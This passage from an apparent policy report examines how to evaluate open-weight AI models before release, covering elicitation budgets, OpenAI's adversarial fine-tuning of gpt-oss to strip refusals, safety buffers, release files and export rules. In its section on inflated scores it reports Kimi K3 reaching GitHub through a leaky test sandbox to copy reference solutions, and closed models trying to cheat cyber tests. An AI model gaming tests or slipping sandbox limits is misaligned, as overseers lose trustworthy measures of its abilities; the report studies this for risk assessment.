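| o1, UK and US government institutes | 10 | none reported |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI | 12 | none reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | 30 | none reported |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | 12 | yes |
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | 10 | none reported |

The number of attempts changes what a score means. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include at least one success. Suppose the model succeeded only once. The chance that this run is among the 12 is:

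12 / 16 = 75 percent

The ordinary success rate for the same record is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who can keep trying and recognize a success, and the lower one to someone with a single chance.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is expensive for long tasks. It also finds the limit only for the scaffold tested, and a different scaffold may level off at a higher score.

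Testers also have to decide which restrictions to remove. In its cyber tests, UK AISI allows internet access and turns off the developer's filters to measure a model's maximum capability. It notes that the public cannot use closed models in this configuration. For an open-weight model, however, a test without filters is close to ordinary use.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make the larger of its two models. They assumed the adversary had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, access to specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

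They studied biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from highly capable there and did not expect fine-tuning to change this. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

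OpenAI trained the model with its own reinforcement learning methods. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. The rest gave it practice in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a command line. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but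 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close without such training.

The cyber training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and that web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to correct through extensive training before release. Fine-tuning on worked examples and having the model choose among several actions added no more than four points.

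More attempts would raise the model's success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues extended a curve fitted to its results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. They think a well-resourced group could do this on its own copy of some software, but that needing so many attempts would deter anyone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

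OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss, even with this training, had not reached High in either area. The study contributed to the decision to publish the weights, and it is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate because OpenAI could use training methods that most outsiders lack.

Still, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full potential. Their training datasets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their scaffolds were simple. They also did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. That filtering seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology-related data. The result may differ from that in *Deep Ignorance* because the researchers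 there tried to remove nearly everything on the unwanted topics.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent. It did not adopt a recommendation to use better scaffolds throughout the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain. Kim and colleagues later succeeded with an optimized scaffold for gpt-oss-20b, which casts some doubt on that expectation, although they tested it on legal questions, which are very different from cyberattacks.

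### Testing with a fixed budget

OpenAI assumed a rich adversary, but Wei and colleagues asked what someone could achieve with eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. This adversary could use the time to make more attempts, run the agent for longer, or improve the agent's instructions, scaffold or model, but could not get help from a stronger model or a human expert.

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a set of security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. They set aside 36 puzzles for the final test. The original agent solved an average of 58 percent in a single attempt, and the best use of the budget improved this by more than 40 percent. The increase is relative, so the new success rate was at least:

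0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81

That means about 29 of the 36 puzzles instead of 21.

Much of this gain probably came from retrying, because the original figure allows one attempt and the improved one allows several. If the agent had a 58 percent chance on every puzzle, two independent attempts would already be enough:

1 − 0.42² ≈ 0.82

Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so retrying would help less than this. Wei and colleagues also found that retrying alone was not the best use of the budget. But the result does not mean that spending $36 made the underlying model 40 percent more capable.

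Wei and colleagues count retrying as a real advantage because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. The gains were larger when the attacker could start again from the same point, as with a private copy of a program, than when a failed attempt had lasting effects, such as a locked account. A single score therefore cannot describe the risk in both situations.

Differences in method may explain why $36 bought a large improvement while OpenAI, with a budget at least 27,000 times as large, found only a small one. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts both before and after training, so retrying could not account for any difference between its scores. It also started with a model that already had extensive training as an agent, and measured the gain on professional challenges instead of high-school ones. The 40 percent figure therefore should not be applied to other models or tasks.

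The method is more useful than the figure because Wei and colleagues plotted performance against spending for each kind of improvement, which lets a reader see what a given budget buys. A developer could publish such curves for a model it plans to release, to show whether a small budget is enough to produce a dangerous result or only a large organization could do it.

### What a given actor could achieve

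Goemans and colleagues propose a standard for elicitation along these lines. They suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its capability, which they think is increasingly hard to find.

To answer this question, testers have to say whom they are worried about. Wei and colleagues in effect tested what an individual could do with a few dollars and a few hours, while Wallace and colleagues tested what a professional team could do with a large budget. Results can be reassuring about one of these actors and alarming about the other. Testers might also cover actors with very little skill.

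With open weights, however, these categories do not stay separate, because a professional team can publish its improved version. The time limit therefore matters as much as the budget. A developer might reasonably conclude that individuals could do little with a model in its first week, but after a year those individuals may have access to whatever the best-funded public project has produced.

### Safety buffers

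A developer can allow for the same uncertainty with a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. If the developer considers a score of 60 percent on some test dangerous and expects enhancements to add up to 15 points before its next assessment, it takes precautions at 45 percent. This works as long as the true elicitation gap is no more than 15 points.

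In 2024, METR suggested adding a safety margin to allow for a developer's own improvements between tests and for outsiders who might enhance a model, particularly if they had stolen its weights. Adding a margin is simpler than testing what many kinds of actor could do with the model, but someone still has to estimate how large the margin should be.

In 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The revision required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, up from three months. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company explained that the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones. But a longer interval gives enhancements more time to accumulate, so the safety margin has to be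 larger.

In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision said the company's testing had involved "significant under-elicitation". The employee thought the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have pushed them over. That reasoning was sound while the distance was large, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds.

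Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development under certain conditions. It added a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes rules for outside review of these reports. An assessment of overall risk can include a margin for later enhancements, but outsiders can judge whether that margin is large enough only if the report states it.

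Open weights make it much harder to choose a buffer because it has to last as long as people might use the weights, not just until the next assessment, as it does for a hosted model. If enhancements added two points a month, a six-month buffer would need to be 12 points and a two-year buffer 48. Gains for an old model probably slow down eventually, but nobody knows in advance when.

Neither a buffer nor a test based on an actor's resources can reliably account for methods that nobody has invented yet, because the test measures what a budget can buy with today's methods and the buffer is a guess about future ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes evaluating a deployment by replacing its users with testers who are at least as capable of causing harm, but points out that a developer probably cannot find testers who match the entire machine learning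 research community.

Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them as they appear. Goemans and colleagues think it is currently hard to base important safety decisions on such forecasts. With open weights, monitoring mainly helps a developer make a better forecast for its next release.

### Marginal and absolute risk

After estimating what others could do with a model, a developer has to decide what to compare that estimate with. Absolute risk is the danger from everything people could do with the model. Marginal risk is only the danger that the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose.

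The case for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have few ways to intervene after publishing gpt-oss. They judged the marginal risk to be small. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do at worst and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

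The marginal risk of releasing a model can change when other developers release theirs, even if the model itself stays the same. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528. Partway through the study, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tests relevant to biological risk. These releases strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss.

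This creates a problem when many developers reason in the same way. Suppose a score of 70 is dangerous, the best open-weight model scores 50, and each new release adds 4 points:

50 → 54 → 58 → 62 → 66 → 70

Each developer can correctly say that its model is only slightly better than the last one, but the fifth release reaches the dangerous level. If users can add 15 points with enhancements, the second release already reaches that level, since 58 + 15 = 73. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a series of releases and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

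A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it does not change with each release. But if one company stops at the threshold and others do not, the public gets the capability anyway. The company can then argue that its restraint achieves little, and the decision again depends on marginal risk.

Open-weight models may also reach the threshold quickly. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI places recent ones only 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber tests. No model in OpenAI's 2025 study could complete a simulated network without hints, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a different one on its own.

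Test scores also don't measure some of what a release adds. Wallace and colleagues give the examples of how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It could therefore give new capabilities to people who cannot run a much larger model with the same scores.

### Scores that are too high

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, but tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, during a test of defensive cybersecurity skills, had found the benchmark's reference solutions on GitHub and used them instead of solving the task. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but it blocked only incoming connections, according to Business Standard.

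Frontier Security ran the test itself, using AISI's Inspect software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Some reports, including The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, instead described the incident as an escape from a British government environment. The model did not attack any outside system.

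Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the model lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The incident shows that Kimi K3 will take an unintended shortcut to reach a goal, but it is little evidence of how well the model can find or fix security flaws. The Next Web (2026) describes the incident as cheating on a test, and a score earned that way would mainly measure the flaw in the test. Liu and Han had to discard some of their coding results for a similar reason.

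Closed models also try to cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models in a set of its cyber tests had tried to, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Testers cannot just cut off the internet, because real users have it and a model may need it to show its full ability. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a browser but blocked both websites with solutions to the challenges and any page that contained an answer. They found no cheating with the browser.

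Even an accurate score can overstate the danger if the test is easier than the real task. In OpenAI's evaluation, every model, including the open-weight ones, beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, but answering such questions is easier than carrying out an experiment.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without access to AI models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of the people with access succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. One plausible reason access did not detectably help is that laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong, and a model can explain these but cannot give them to a novice.

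The trial nearly meets the standard Goemans and colleagues propose, because it measured what a particular kind of person could achieve with a model in a limited time. It does not show what an expert could do with the same help. Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Novices might also do better with the stronger models released since.

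## What developers and regulators need to know at release

After testing what others could build from a model, a developer has to decide what to report and to whom. Most developers publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The developer's managers need this information to decide whether to publish the weights, and regulators need it to decide whether to ask for more tests or warn network defenders.

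The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A low score on such a test therefore means little unless the reader also knows how hard the testers tried to raise it.

### The information item by item

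The table lists what a release file for an open-weight model should contain.

| Information | Decision it serves | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and excluded data | Whether a law applies, and what outsiders might add back | The developer |
| Scores at several token budgets and numbers of attempts | Whether a small budget is enough to do harm | The developer, or anyone after release |
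| Scores with the best public scaffold and after fine-tuning | Whether to publish the weights | The developer, or outside testers with full access |
| Effort spent on elicitation | How far to trust a low score | Whoever ran the tests |
| Tamper resistance | Whether to count built-in limits as protection | The developer, with outsiders trying to undo the limits |
| Comparison with available models | How much risk the release adds | Government institutes or other independent testers |
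| Hardware and running cost | Which kinds of actor to plan for | The developer or a hosting company |
| Forecast of later gains | How large a safety buffer to leave | The developer, with outside forecasters |
| Triggers for retesting | When to stop relying on the file | The developer sets them, and anyone can watch for them |

Training compute matters for assessing risk as well as for legal thresholds. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so tests of the released version understate the risk more for larger models. The entry on excluded data should name the subjects excluded, the share of documents removed and the stage of training at which this was done. For example, Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably left more hacking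 knowledge in the weights than filtering from the start would have.

Scores at several budgets show how performance rises with the budget. The file should also explain what a score counts. UK AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps, but TechInformed reports that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore completed a smaller share of the work than of the steps.

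Evaluation results after fine-tuning matter most for the release decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passes an evaluation can have derivatives that would fail it, and nobody has to test these derivatives before people use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning.

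The entry on elicitation should give the working time, the compute, the scaffolds the testers tried, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. It should also describe the adversary the testers assumed. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would set these before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a company that gets a worrying score could decide afterwards that only an implausibly skilled attacker would achieve it.

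For tamper resistance, the file should report how much training it took to restore a blocked ability and which kinds of modification the testers tried, because a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is of little use without those details. Tse and colleagues warn that the tests for such defenses can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They want developers to state this extra uncertainty whenever they estimate the remaining risk.

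A comparison with other models is fair only if the testers put the same effort into each one. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. Other developers may be tempted to put more effort into the rivals, because a strong rival makes their own release look harmless. An independent tester has less reason to favor either result.

Forecasts are the least reliable item because nobody can predict a method that does not exist yet. A developer can still give a range, a period and its assumptions, such as "3 to 10 points in the first year from public scaffolds and training data". Others can check the forecast later, and a developer whose forecasts are repeatedly too low will have to leave a larger buffer next time.

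Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release materially changes. These triggers mostly cover what the developer does. Once the weights are public, the file also needs triggers for what other people do, such as producing a derivative that beats the best score in the file by a set margin. Retesting at that point can still warn defenders and improve the decision about the next model.

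### A release file for an invented model

Suppose a company plans to publish Heron-70B, an invented model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The company tests it on 100 cyber tasks and regards a score of 60 percent, by any affordable method, as dangerous. Its results are:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Released version, one attempt | 12% |
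| Refusals removed, one attempt | 21% |
| Refusals removed, ten attempts | 46% |
| Ten attempts with the best public scaffold | 49% |
| Ten attempts with that scaffold, after fine-tuning on cyber tasks | 57% |

An ordinary model card might include only the first row, which is 48 points below the dangerous level. The second row is still 39 points below it.

Most of the increase comes from retrying. Suppose that without refusals the model has a 70 percent chance per attempt on 20 of the tasks, a 30 percent chance on another 20, a 10 percent chance on 10, and no chance on the other 50. The expected number of tasks solved is then:

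one attempt: 14 + 6 + 1 = 21

ten attempts: 20.0 + 19.4 + 6.5 ≈ 46

Retrying alone could never raise the score above 50 percent, so its curve would still be reassuring. The scaffold mainly makes the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Fine-tuning raises the score above 50 percent, which means it has made some previously unsolvable tasks solvable.

The rest of the file is short:

| Item | Entry |
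|---|---|
| Excluded data | None related to hacking |
| Elicitation effort | 12 engineer-weeks; 3,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, or $6,000 at $2 an hour; score still rising at the end |
| Tamper resistance | Further training removed the refusals for less than $100 |
| Best available open-weight model | 50% with the same scaffold, attempts and fine-tuning |
| Hardware and cost | One 80-gigabyte chip at 4 bits per weight; about $0.50 an attempt |
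| Forecast | 3 to 10 more points in the first year |
| Retest when | A public derivative scores 62% or more, or a new scaffold adds 5 points to a similar model |

With these entries, the company can no longer say that Heron-70B is safely below the line. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the margin of error for a score of 57 percent is:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) ≈ 0.10

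The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 47 to 67 percent. Under the forecast, the central estimate would rise to between 60 and 67 percent within a year. The testers stopped before finding the limit of fine-tuning.

The file does not show that the model is dangerous either. A rival model that anyone can download scores only 7 points lower, and some of that difference may be due to chance. Before release, the company could reduce the uncertainty by testing on 400 tasks, which would halve the margin of error, and by fine-tuning until the score levels off. Neither step looked necessary from the single-attempt score.

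### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers of the most advanced models must evaluate those models, according to Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect their systems, even if they release the models under an open license.

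Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. The Code goes further than the American laws on elicitation. It asks signatories to match what realistic misusers could get out of a model, and to make safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model. This covers much of the list above but leaves much to the company's judgment. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

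California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither requires budget curves or tests after fine-tuning, so the public learns about whichever tests the company chose to run. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about such risks and left the technical measures to developers.

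Heron-70B would fall below all of these compute thresholds, and so would DeepSeek-V3, which took about half as much compute to train as Heron-70B. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first need evidence like that in the file. Enhancement would not push a model over a threshold either. The 3,000 GPU-hours that raised Heron-70B's score by 8 points would add only about 0.1 percent to its training compute.

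Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, revised in January 2025, recommends judging a model by the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, and includes advice for developers of open models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, as CTC Sentinel (2026) reports. The order also required a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

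### What developers disclose in practice

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

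One criterion was whether a framework describes how post-training enhancements affect the assessment of a model's capabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent each. Anthropic took widely accessible enhancements into account, and Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to follow progress in fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less.

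Scores on related criteria varied widely:

| Criterion | Highest score | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90% | Five companies at 0% |
| Stating how often to repeat evaluations | Anthropic, 100% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Tracking outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten companies at 10% or less |
| Letting outside testers report without interference | None | All twelve at 0% |

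Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in compute to determine how often it would test. The South Korean company Naver planned to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and based the criteria on its own model of good risk management, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The frameworks have changed since then. But strict marking alone does not easily explain the result on enhancements, because most companies barely addressed the subject. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which make many of the leading open-weight models, were not among the 12 companies scored.

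In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations that fit the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Evaluations for one family met all four criteria, while those for most families met none.

The gpt-oss release came much closer than most to providing everything on the list. OpenAI reported the training time and the hardware needed to run the model. It also published the results of adversarial fine-tuning, compared them with other open-weight models, and listed which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it had followed. METR (2025), one of those reviewers, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had incorporated 9. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had at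 least partly addressed all six.

The review also shows why a file should explain how much each test contributed to the decision. OpenAI's results had exceeded the baselines on three of four biology evaluations, so METR considered the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important to whether the model reached OpenAI's "High" level, and asked for extra checks of it. A reader who saw only the final judgment would not know how much it depended on a single benchmark. OpenAI also did not disclose a forecast of later gains or the conditions that would trigger retesting.

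Many other developers publish far less. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit the company to publishing one. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, even though the model had state-of-the-art results in searching and browsing the web. Outsiders assessed it only after its release.

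Defenders can learn what to expect from an outside assessment after release, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the month Moonshot released it. But Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary assessment of its cyber abilities between those dates. Eleven days is enough time to run existing tests on a hosted model, but not to complete the 12 engineer-weeks of work in the Heron file unless a large team works in parallel. Fine-tuning tests also require access to the weights.

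### Costs to developers and risks of disclosure

The entries in a full release file that reveal the most about enhancements are also the most expensive to produce. The ten-attempt test of Heron-70B took 1,000 attempts and cost about $500. Fine-tuning cost $6,000, and the engineers' time cost far more than either. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure computing budget, which few small developers could afford to imitate. Casper and colleagues add that tests involving tampering are especially hard to run across the thousands of models on a platform such as Hugging Face, because each test requires additional training.

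Mougán and colleagues apply the legal principle of proportionality to the choice of evaluations. A regulator would require an evaluation only if it provides enough information to be useful, and would choose the least burdensome among equally effective ones. This is currently difficult because researchers rarely record how much their evaluations cost or compare their value with that of alternatives. The entry on elicitation effort would supply some of this information.

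The requirements could also depend on how capable a model is. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, standardized tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. A student who fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model could refer to the base model's file and describe only what has changed. This would not work if the base model has no file, or if the further training is meant to teach a dangerous skill.

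A model well below the frontier can still be dangerous. Heron-70B might get only a simple test, which would miss the effect of fine-tuning. A cheap first round of tests for every general-purpose model, covering retries and a modest fine-tuning run, would help identify which models need the expensive tests.

Publishing some of the details would help people misuse the model. If testers find a dataset that restores a removed ability, or a scaffold that makes attacks much more reliable, publishing it would save attackers the work of finding it themselves. A public file can give the scores, the approximate cost, the type of adversary and the kinds of technique. Developers can share the exact training data, working attacks and detailed failures of safeguards only with regulators and vetted testers. SB 53 allows companies to leave out material for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets if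 they describe and justify what they withhold.

When developers keep test details secret, a regulator without enough technical staff may not notice that a test was weak, and outside researchers cannot correct its flaws. Companies may also withhold embarrassing results by labeling them hazardous. The details readers need to judge a test seldom have to be secret. Publishing the number of attempts, the token budget, the engineer-weeks and whether the score was still rising would give an attacker almost no help.

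### Releasing models in tiers

A release file is most useful if different results lead to different decisions. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers make a model only as open as they can show is safe. Most models could still have fully open weights. A model that crosses a risk threshold but has clear scientific value might go only to researchers whose identity and security the developer has checked, much as biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank admit approved users. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox that prevents them from copying its weights.

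Tse and colleagues describe a similar scheme with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. Heron-70B seems to fit the green zone if the company considers only the single-attempt score. Based on the complete file, it belongs in the yellow zone, at least until the further tests are done.

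A model's zone can also depend on factors outside the model. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model that is too risky while a widespread software flaw remains unrepaired could become acceptable a few months later, once the flaw is fixed. In that case, the file can list what must happen before the weights are released.

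Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds for dangerous abilities, along with documented test methods, because formal international standards take too long. Without common thresholds, one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company flagged for potential help with weapons of mass destruction, with an update of DeepSeek-R1 that had open weights and scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may have differed in that ability. The public could not tell, because Anthropic had not disclosed its specific tests and thresholds.

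Restricted access also has practical problems. Checking users and maintaining a sandbox cost money, and a single approved researcher can turn a yellow release into a green one by leaking the weights. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

If a low score leads to a more open release, tiers also give developers who want to publish their weights a reason to make fewer attempts and skip the fine-tuning when they test. A tiered system therefore has to treat missing or weak tests as a reason for caution, and place a model in the green zone only if the developer has documented a serious attempt to raise the score.

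## Where control can still be applied

Release tiers affect a model only while its developer has the only copy of the weights. After that, websites distribute the files, hosts run the model for customers, programmers modify it, and cloud providers rent out chips. Each of them can see part of what is happening and stop some of it, and so can the people defending potential targets. Control is strongest before the weights are released and at the target, which defenders can protect without knowing which model an attacker will use.

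### The decision to release

Before release, the developer can review its test results and withhold the weights, which prevents all use of them. It can also publish a weaker version or delay release until others have fixed the flaws the model finds. But it cannot prevent harm that its tests failed to predict, or harm from an equally capable model that someone else publishes.

In most cases the developer makes this decision alone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize the lack of a shared standard for making it. They write that OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own rules and without outside oversight, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

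Some Chinese developers became more cautious in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.AI warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Safety may not be the only motive. Stanford researcher Graham Webster writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

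### China's draft export controls

A government can also step in at this point. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rules for large models. A company would need a license to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

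- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, meet the second condition. DeepSeek-V3, trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls far short of the first. The ranking could cover smaller models, but a model's place in it depends on what other developers have released. A model in eleventh place would not be covered even if it were stronger than the previous year's leader. The ranking also would not account for a scaffold that somebody builds after the export.

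Some other entries in the draft do cover enhancements. Companies would need a license for some AI tools that find software flaws, and for technology above certain performance levels that lets agents plan, use tools and cooperate with each other. The draft would ban exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defense systems or core government systems.

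The exceptions are broad, however. The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, so a scaffold whose code is on GitHub would presumably be free to spread. Companies that want to open-source a restricted technology may qualify for "automatic authorization". A ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing, but the analyst Alex Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). If clearance really is automatic, the government would get a record of each release but not prevent any.

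Under the draft, foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API or an app, but a company would need a license to install the model on servers abroad. Colville expects the license requirement could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

The consultation closed on November 15. Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal on November 20, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But since October 16, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this includes licensing model weights for use abroad. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the registration requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing very large models.

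### The dispute in the United States

In July 2026, the White House was considering bans on specific Chinese models and preferred these to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. No such ban seems to have followed by early December. As of mid-October, the US government had not placed Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) sees a narrower approach emerging that combines limits on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation, and support for American open-weight models.

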